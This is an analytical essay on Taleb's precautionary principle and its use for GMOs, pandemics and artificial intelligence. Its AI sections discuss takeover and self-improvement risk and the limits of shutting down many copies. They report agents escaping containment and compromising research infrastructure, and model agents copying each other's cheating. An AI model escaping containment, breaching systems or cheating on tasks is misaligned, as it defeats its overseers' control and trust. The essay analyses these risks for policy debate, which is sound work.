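*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) applies the same concern with survival to whole societies. Taleb wrote it with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, who study complex systems. Precautionary principles were already common in environmental law. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Taleb and his colleagues wanted what they call a "non-naive" version, which applies to far fewer cases but is much stricter in those.

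Their test is whether harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. Where harm stays local, as in a car crash, ordinary weighing of costs and benefits is good enough. They sort risks as follows:

| | Harm stays local | Harm can spread through the system |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Precautionary principle |

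In the bottom right corner, whoever proposes an action must show with near-certainty that it is safe, and nobody else has to show that it is dangerous. In *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson*, Taleb explained the reasoning to the podcaster Tim Ferriss by asking whether he would board a plane if the airline was unsure of the pilot's skills. Ferriss said no, without needing evidence that the pilot was bad.

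For the same reason, Taleb thinks that people who distrust climate models should want less pollution. Doubt about a model widens the range of possible outcomes, including the worst ones. This hardly matters with thin tails, where the chance of ruin might rise from 10^−40 to 10^−30, but with fat tails the chance starts much higher and rises substantially.

The standard of near-certainty is already hard to meet, and Taleb and colleagues make it harder by arguing that controlled experiments cannot reveal every effect of a change to a complex system. If they are right, no one proposing such a change can prove it harmless. The realistic way to satisfy them is to show that any harm would stay local, or to put up barriers that keep it local.

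### Small risks, many times over

The case for such strictness is again repetition. If an action carries a probability p of ruin and people take it n times, the chance of ruin at some point is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 1% after 100 exposures, 10% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000, and it approaches certainty as exposures continue. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable, because any argument that justifies taking the risk once will also justify taking it again.

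The formula assumes that the exposures are independent and that the risk doesn't fall over time. If people learn from experience and the risk halves after every 1,000 exposures, the total never exceeds about 18%, however long they continue. The total can also stay low if the exposures aren't independent. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being deadly, and a deadly one would kill everybody at its first use. If people survive the first use, later uses are safe, so the total risk stays at 1 in 10,000. Ruin is therefore inevitable only for a society that keeps accepting new, independent risks of similar size. That is a reason to reduce such risks, but it doesn't make each one equivalent to certain death.

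Survival so far is weak evidence that a risk is small. At the usual 95% confidence level, thirty safe trials are compatible with a risk of almost 10% per trial, and ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 safe trials. Taleb and colleagues compare people who infer safety from a few trials to someone who thinks Russian roulette is safe because the last player lived. Taleb and colleagues do trust the record of nature, which has survived trillions of small variations over three billion years.

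### Sparrows and reactors

Taleb's example of a disastrous intervention is Mao's campaign against sparrows. He tells Walker that it caused China's Great Famine, because sparrows eat insects, and that the people responsible "didn't see it coming". Both claims are too strong. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese counties by how suitable their habitat was for sparrows. Before the campaign began in 1958, farm output did not differ with sparrow habitat. Afterwards, rice yields fell by an extra 5.3% and wheat yields by an extra 8.7% for each standard deviation of greater suitability.

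They estimate that killing sparrows explains about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields and nearly 2 million deaths. Other researchers put the famine's total death toll between 16.5 and 45 million. The state worsened the famine by demanding more grain from the counties that had lost the most birds, apparently because it expected their harvests to improve. Scientists had warned Mao. The biologist Zhu Xi told him that Frederick the Great had tried to eliminate sparrows in Prussia in 1744, but had to import birds after outbreaks of pests.

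China took sparrows off its list of pests in 1960, and rice and wheat yields gradually recovered. The ecological damage was reversible, although the deaths from starvation were not. The campaign is therefore a good example of a large intervention in a poorly understood system, but not of ruin in the strict sense. Taleb partly allows for this when he tells Walker that his principle also requires the harm to multiply.

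Nuclear power is an example of a risk the principle does not always cover. Taleb tells Walker that a small reactor exploding in California does nothing to one in Bogotá. The 2014 paper is more guarded. It exempts nuclear energy only in small quantities, calls for the principle in large ones, and raises concerns about waste that stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Size matters because harm usually grows faster than its cause, as a fall from ten metres injures a person far more than ten falls from one metre. Taleb told Ferriss that Chernobyl was too big, and that ten small reactors are unlikely to blow up together. Read, a co-author of the paper, disagrees about the exemption, which suggests that the test leaves more room for judgement than intended.

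### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues argue that genetically modified organisms (GMOs) fail the test even in small amounts. Modified plants can cross with wild ones, and nobody can then separate the two. Farmers also grow GMOs as monocultures, and by 2014 modified varieties made up almost 90% of US corn and 94% of soybeans. Traditional breeding changes plants slowly, so a harmful variety tends to die out where it arose. Genetic engineers can put a fish gene into a tomato, and the result can spread widely before anybody has seen how it behaves.

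Walker asks whether the principle covers only the use of a technology, since otherwise it would justify burning the pea plants with which Gregor Mendel began modern genetics. Taleb agrees. He opposes releasing GMOs into nature but says, "You can't stop research." Separating research from release works well for a plant in a sealed greenhouse, but less well when the research itself can do the damage, as when a laboratory studies a dangerous virus that might escape. By the principle's own logic, an experiment should be judged by whether its effects can be contained.

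Defenders of GMOs reply that genes move between species in nature too, that farmers have always altered crops, and that the World Health Organization has found no ill effects. Taleb and colleagues answer that natural transfers survived a long process of selection, and that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence of safety. They are right that about thirty years of commercial planting cannot rule out a small yearly risk. But they show only that a gene can spread, not that its spread would be catastrophic. A gene generally multiplies in the wild only if it helps the plants that carry it. Resistance to a weedkiller gives no advantage where nobody sprays, and it will tend to die out there if it makes plants any less able to survive or reproduce.

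They also reject the question "are you a biologist?", because nobody asks an expert on roulette odds whether he is a carpenter. The comparison works against them, because a probabilist can calculate the odds if the wheel is fair, but someone who knows how wheels are built has to check whether it is. Similarly, biologists have to determine whether a gene can cause harm that spreads, and the principle applies only if it can.

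The health argument is weaker than the ecological one, and it has a further problem. Taleb and colleagues count GMOs as systemic partly because nearly everybody eats corn in some form, yet they exempt vaccines, which billions of people also receive. Taleb told Ferriss that vaccines are exempt because they don't affect people who haven't taken them. But eating modified corn doesn't harm people who haven't eaten it either, although corn syrup is harder to avoid than an injection.

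### The Covid note of January 2020

The principle had its most important practical test in a short note of 26 January 2020, when China had already restricted travel for tens of millions of people. In *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) warned that the new coronavirus was an extremely fat-tailed risk. They argued that early estimates of how fast it spread and how many it killed were probably too low, partly because deaths come weeks after infections and partly because a few people infect very many others. They called on governments to restrict movement at once, before anyone knew the true figures.

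Taleb tells Walker that the remedy is to cut the distribution into parts, so that an outbreak in one part cannot grow to the size of the whole. Because infections multiply, halving contacts does far more than halve an outbreak. If each case infects 1.25 others instead of 2.5, the tenth round brings about 9 new cases instead of 9,500. Taleb complained to Ferriss that the United States had lockdowns but no "lockouts". He would have relied mainly on testing at borders, a modern form of the quarantine stations that Venice and the Ottomans used.

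Norman and colleagues wrote that restricting movement would cost something, while failing to do so would eventually "cost everything", in this outbreak or a later one. Covid killed millions of people but did not come close to ending humanity, so the argument depends on future outbreaks and assumes they will not become less dangerous. Better medicine might make them less dangerous, though Norman and colleagues argue that more travel is increasing the danger. But the advice was sound even without an appeal to extinction, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis that accounted for fat tails could have supported it. Early restrictions cost much less than a pandemic, governments can lift them if the alarm proves false, and the benefit of acting shrinks with every round of infection.

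### Too many systemic risks

Walker's main objection is that people can tell a story in which almost any risk is systemic, and that policymakers have to choose among them because preparing for each one is expensive. Taleb first replies that he believes in survival, and that a society which doesn't take such risks seriously will not survive. That doesn't help policymakers choose, but the restrictions he then points to in the non-naive version of the principle do. The principle applies only if there is a way for harm to spread, so a story alone is not enough. A claim that a monster lives in Loch Ness doesn't trigger it, since even a real monster would threaten only people near the lake.

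Taleb also gave Ferriss a rough ranking of risks, with pandemics first and wars a close second, and a rule of thumb that a risk is thin-tailed if somebody can insure it. He thinks the necessary rules are few and simple. Much of what he recommends is not doing things, which helps his case because it takes less money than preparing for disasters. But it still means giving up some crops and travel, and the principle doesn't provide a way to choose between two dangers that both meet its test.

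In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that every option carries risks, so a principle that forbids risky actions would forbid all the options, including doing nothing. Banning a new crop may leave people hungry, and closing nuclear plants may mean burning more coal.

Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. In most cases this is a good reply. Hunger in one region is terrible but does not threaten the species, so if only the new crop could do that, the principle clearly rejects the crop. This is uncomfortable, because a slight chance of ruin would outweigh any number of certain deaths, though Taleb and colleagues deny that GMOs are needed to prevent hunger. They blame hunger on bad policy, including the use of over 40% of US corn to make fuel. Their reply fails when ruin is possible on both sides.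 Ferriss could refuse the doubtful pilot because he could take another plane, but a society that regards unchecked climate change as a risk of ruin may find that every way of stopping it carries systemic risk too.

For such cases Taleb and colleagues prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new remedy, because remedies have unforeseen side effects. This favours burning less fuel over engineering the climate and, in an epidemic, cutting flights over inventing a treatment. But removing things can have unforeseen effects too, as Mao's campaign to exterminate sparrows did.

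### Infinite costs

The deeper problem is how Taleb and colleagues measure ruin. They add up harm over all the time it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite, and any chance of it above zero gives an infinite expected harm that no finite benefit can outweigh. But then a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has the same expected harm as a one-in-two chance, and once every option carries some chance of ruin, the calculation cannot rank them. Doing nothing also carries some chance, since the fossil record contains mass extinctions that people didn't cause.

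They deal with this partly by treating some risks, such as those from everyday natural variation, as practically zero. That is sensible, but someone then has to decide how small a probability counts as zero, and the principle was supposed to work without estimating probabilities. They also say that gains are "necessarily finite", but by their own method of adding up over time, a discovery that permanently protected humanity from some cause of extinction would have an infinite benefit.

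One repair is to drop the infinity and choose the option with the lowest total chance of ruin, considering other consequences only to break ties. This would permit a technology that adds a one-in-a-million risk of ruin if it removes a one-in-a-thousand risk. Another is to treat extinction as a very large but finite loss. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, and counting future generations makes the expected loss far larger. Both repairs keep most of the caution Taleb wants, but they need at least rough estimates of probability.

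Taleb reasons this way himself when he has to. He argues that nobody should drink a glass of water merely because there is no evidence of poison, and Ferriss asked him why the same argument did not apply to a new Covid vaccine. Taleb answered that the vaccine had to be compared with the disease. He was wary at first but changed his mind after about a billion doses, when he judged that any serious genetic harm would already have shown up in the earliest cases.

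## Whether the principle applies to artificial intelligence

In *Meditations on Extremistan*, Walker brings up AI right after Taleb agrees that the precautionary principle applies to releasing a technology but not to research. Walker concedes that the AI of 2024 did no systemic harm and therefore didn't warrant precaution. He then asks about AI on the verge of recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Taleb answers that he sees no reason to stop AI for fear that it will reproduce itself, "given a robot cannot climb stairs". He calls the idea of a robot colony taking over the world a stretch of the imagination.

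Walker replies that most people who worry about AI don't regard robotics as the constraint. Taleb grants that the technology would become risky as it became autonomous, but he is not alarmed. He says that anyone can shut down a computer and that AI has "so many steps to make" before it is equivalent to a colony of humans. Walker says only the first step, automating AI research, matters, because an AI that could make itself smarter would find robotics much easier. Taleb wants to see whether AI can do that first. If it can, he says, "then you put constraints", but "you can't put constraints ahead of time on research."

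Much later, Walker asks whether governments have become better at dealing with tail risk. Taleb says no, and adds that people who understand fat tails think differently about AI: "Once AI starts multiplying, let me know." These are quick answers in a conversation mostly about other things, so it is fairer to ask what his principle implies than to hold him to his exact words.

### Stairs and switches

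The remark about stairs was already out of date in 2024, when stair-climbing robots had been on sale for years. It is also irrelevant by Taleb's own standard. The 2014 paper on the principle by Taleb and colleagues lists financial crises, pandemics and invasive species as examples of fat-tailed harm. A financial crisis can spread without a physical body because firms are connected, and a software fault can spread for the same reason.

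Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use 1,000 different programs, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. About ten will fail, and a year with more than 25 failures would be extraordinary. If all the hospitals use the same AI model, and it has the same 1% chance of failing, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year every hospital fails at once. The average is ten failures a year in both cases, but only the second has a fat tail. Taleb and colleagues make much the same complaint about farmers who all plant one crop. (Hospitals can usually repair their software, though, so a failure like this would spread without being irreversible, and the principle requires both.)

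Something can also cause harm without being autonomous. A virus can, and Taleb wants to keep modified corn out of the fields even though it is less autonomous than a chatbot.

The off switch is a better answer. The largest models need specialised chips in big data centres, which is the kind of natural barrier Taleb likes. But the off switch becomes less reassuring as the number of copies grows. If the people in charge have a 99% chance of finding and stopping any one copy, and the chances are independent, they have a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 copies and almost no chance of stopping all of 1,000. They also have to be willing to shut the system down, which is harder once banks and hospitals depend on it. Developers have since disclosed cases of AI agents leaving the environments meant to contain them. In July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the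 road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, but only after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

### Waiting for evidence

Of Taleb's answers, his proposal to wait fits worst with his earlier work. He and his colleagues wrote in 2014 that where ruin is possible, the evidence arrives only when it is too late to prevent the disaster. They thought a society that prepares only for the kinds of disaster it has already had is certain to go extinct. The Covid note of January 2020 followed this reasoning.

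They also did not ask for a detailed account of the harm. They argued that scientists can establish that a risk is systemic by studying how connected the system is, "without determining the specifics". They observed that many people have trouble imagining all the ways GMOs could cause damage, and they spelled out the dangers to help. But with AI, Taleb treats the difficulty of imagining a takeover as a reason not to worry.

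Taleb could reasonably reply that he proposes to wait only for self-improvement, which is a warning sign that would come before ruin. Whether the warning comes early enough depends on how fast AI would improve afterwards. Suppose the first generation of AI built mainly by AI takes 12 months, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. All the later generations together would take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, so a government that needs a year to pass a law would be too late. If each generation instead took 90% as long as the one before, the later ones would take nine years in total, and the government would have plenty of time. No real process runs through endless generations, since making chips and running experiments take time. But the outcome still depends heavily on a ratio that nobody knows, and Taleb treated uncertainty about Covid's growth rate as a reason to act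 sooner.

In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström uses a passage from *The Black Swan* to argue against dismissing future AI. Taleb wrote that a Stone Age thinker asked to predict the future would have to foresee the wheel, but anyone who could describe a wheel would already be well on the way to building one. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi similarly argues that nobody can specify what a machine would have to do to build a smarter machine, and concludes that there is no rational basis for concern. Häggström replies that Taleb was asking for humility about predictions, whereas Hattiangadi's argument would dismiss every technology that does not exist yet. He recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" in September 1933, one day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

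One famous mistake proves little, since plenty of predicted technologies never arrived. But if a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm, as Taleb believes about ruin, the misses deserve more weight. Häggström doesn't discuss the interview, but Taleb ends the argument with Walker by saying that "we're talking speculatively", which sounds closer to Hattiangadi's view than to *The Black Swan*.

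### How much AI research AI now does

Taleb wanted to see whether AI could automate AI research, and there is now some evidence. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers humans "central to AI development".

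METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

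Such figures are uncertain in two ways. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at METR's pace that shifts the date of any milestone by only about four months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious doubt. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents manage on the company's real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which is a delay of a year and a half at METR's pace. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, and if that continues, the delay will keep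 growing.

Even the higher figures describe partial automation, which is not the full loop that Walker asked about. If AI does a share *f* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − f)

so automating half of the work doubles the pace, and automating 90% makes research ten times as fast. However good the AI is at its share, people limit the total until *f* is close to 1. It therefore matters what kind of work is left. METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, Help Net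 Security reports, although these figures only run to July.

The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, which Anthropic gave access to internal data and staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration and found no bottleneck that would prevent more. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that its model Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, which implies that people were still leading it in 2026.

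Taleb never told Walker how much automation would meet his condition for constraints. It has probably been met if a substantial speed-up is enough, but not if AI must improve itself without people. Saying "Let's see" also assumes that someone can observe the change. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. They add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Such acceleration is a poor trigger for public rules because it appears first inside a private company, in figures the company can withhold.

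### Consensus and discovery

Whether AI can take over the rest of the work depends partly on whether it can have new ideas. Walker asks whether language models had produced no original scientific insights because they are "fundamentally Gaussian". Taleb rejects this explanation. He says a language model picks its words roughly in proportion to their probability, so it reflects what makes sense to most people, which he calls the reverse of scientific research. As an example, he describes asking ChatGPT whom a diplomat called Carathéodory, a relative of the mathematician, represented at the Congress of Berlin in 1878. Because the name is Greek, ChatGPT answered that he was the foreign minister of Greece, but he represented the Ottoman Empire. Taleb thinks business is similar to research, since somebody has already tried any idea that makes sense.

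Taleb allows an exception for insights that a model's randomness may one day produce by mistake, and this exception turned out to be large. If a model finds a correct new proof once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. A computer can check the proofs and discard the failures. The loss from each failure is small and the gain from a success may be large, which is the sort of payoff Taleb has recommended throughout his career.

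In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture on the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, so the model was not repeating the consensus.

Taleb's view is stronger when answers can't be checked quickly. Choosing a research direction is an example, because someone with good judgement would have to read all 5,000 suggestions. The evaluations that METR's staff rejected were also work of this kind. AI research involves both kinds of work. A training run produces a score that a computer can read, but deciding which runs are worth the money still takes judgement.

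### Research inside the laboratory

The best defence of Taleb's position is that his principle never covered research and applies only where somebody can identify a way for harm to spread. Without the exemption for research, the principle would rule out Mendel's experiments with peas. But the exemption is hard to apply to companies that use their newest models to help build the next ones. A model that writes code and monitors training runs is already in use, even if no customer has access to it. It can do damage through the systems it works on, as the breach at OpenAI showed, or by passing flaws on to a successor that the company later releases.

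Mendel's garden was acceptable because little could escape from it. An AI company can try to meet the same standard by isolating its computers, restricting what agents can reach, and having people check each new model before it does any work. Research would then continue under conditions set in advance. The principle seems to imply this approach, but Taleb told Walker that nobody can do it.

Some people in the industry want rules of this kind. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Rivals and governments may not agree to them, so Taleb could still be right that constraints are impractical. But impracticality didn't stop him from arguing for constraints on GMOs, where he and his colleagues recommended obstruction and inaction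 as "important strategies" against "headlong experimentation with global ruin" by people with short-term interests. That description seems to fit an AI company racing its competitors as much as it fits a seed company, unless AI cannot cause ruin, which is the point in dispute.

It is fair to demand an explanation of how harm could spread, and people who fear AI often leave this vague. Saying that an AI will become smarter than people and then wipe them out describes an outcome without a mechanism. Shared faults are one possible mechanism, and AI agents that copy themselves from computer to computer would be another.

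### Agents that learn from one another

Bad behaviour might also pass from one agent to the next, which is closer to the multiplying that Taleb has in mind. (Companies already start thousands of copies of a model whenever they like. He presumably means multiplication that nobody controls.)

Suppose that an agent becomes 40 percentage points more likely to cheat on a task after seeing another agent cheat and get away with it. If two otherwise honest agents can see each act of cheating, it leads to 0.8 new acts on average and the habit dies out, but if three can see it, it leads to 1.2 and the habit spreads. The 40-point figure is invented, but epidemics follow the same arithmetic, which suggests the remedy Taleb recommended for Covid, cutting connections.

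Even then, AI would not be multiplying in a way that should worry Taleb, because the agents would be copying a habit rather than themselves, and whoever runs them could probably correct the cheating. But a fault that starts in one agent could spread to many others. Under the 2014 paper, that is a reason to find out how many agents are connected, and to what, before the damage is serious.

### Taleb on AI since 2024

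Taleb's public remarks on AI in January 2025 and in February and October 2026 mostly concerned overvalued shares and bankruptcies among software companies. InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, covers the October remarks, which he made to Bloomberg Television. Taleb said that naive investors were buying shares in any company connected with AI because they assumed a technology that changes the world must enrich its developers. He thinks the pioneers hardly ever get the money. Apple practically founded the market for personal computers and later came close to bankruptcy, while IBM took the lead and then had its own crisis.

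Taleb also said that a new technology becomes a danger to its creators, but he was talking about their business prospects, not runaway AI. None of these remarks shows that he changed his mind about precaution, because investors could lose their money whether or not the technology is dangerous. Personal computers spread everywhere while the companies that pioneered them got into trouble, and the same could happen with AI.
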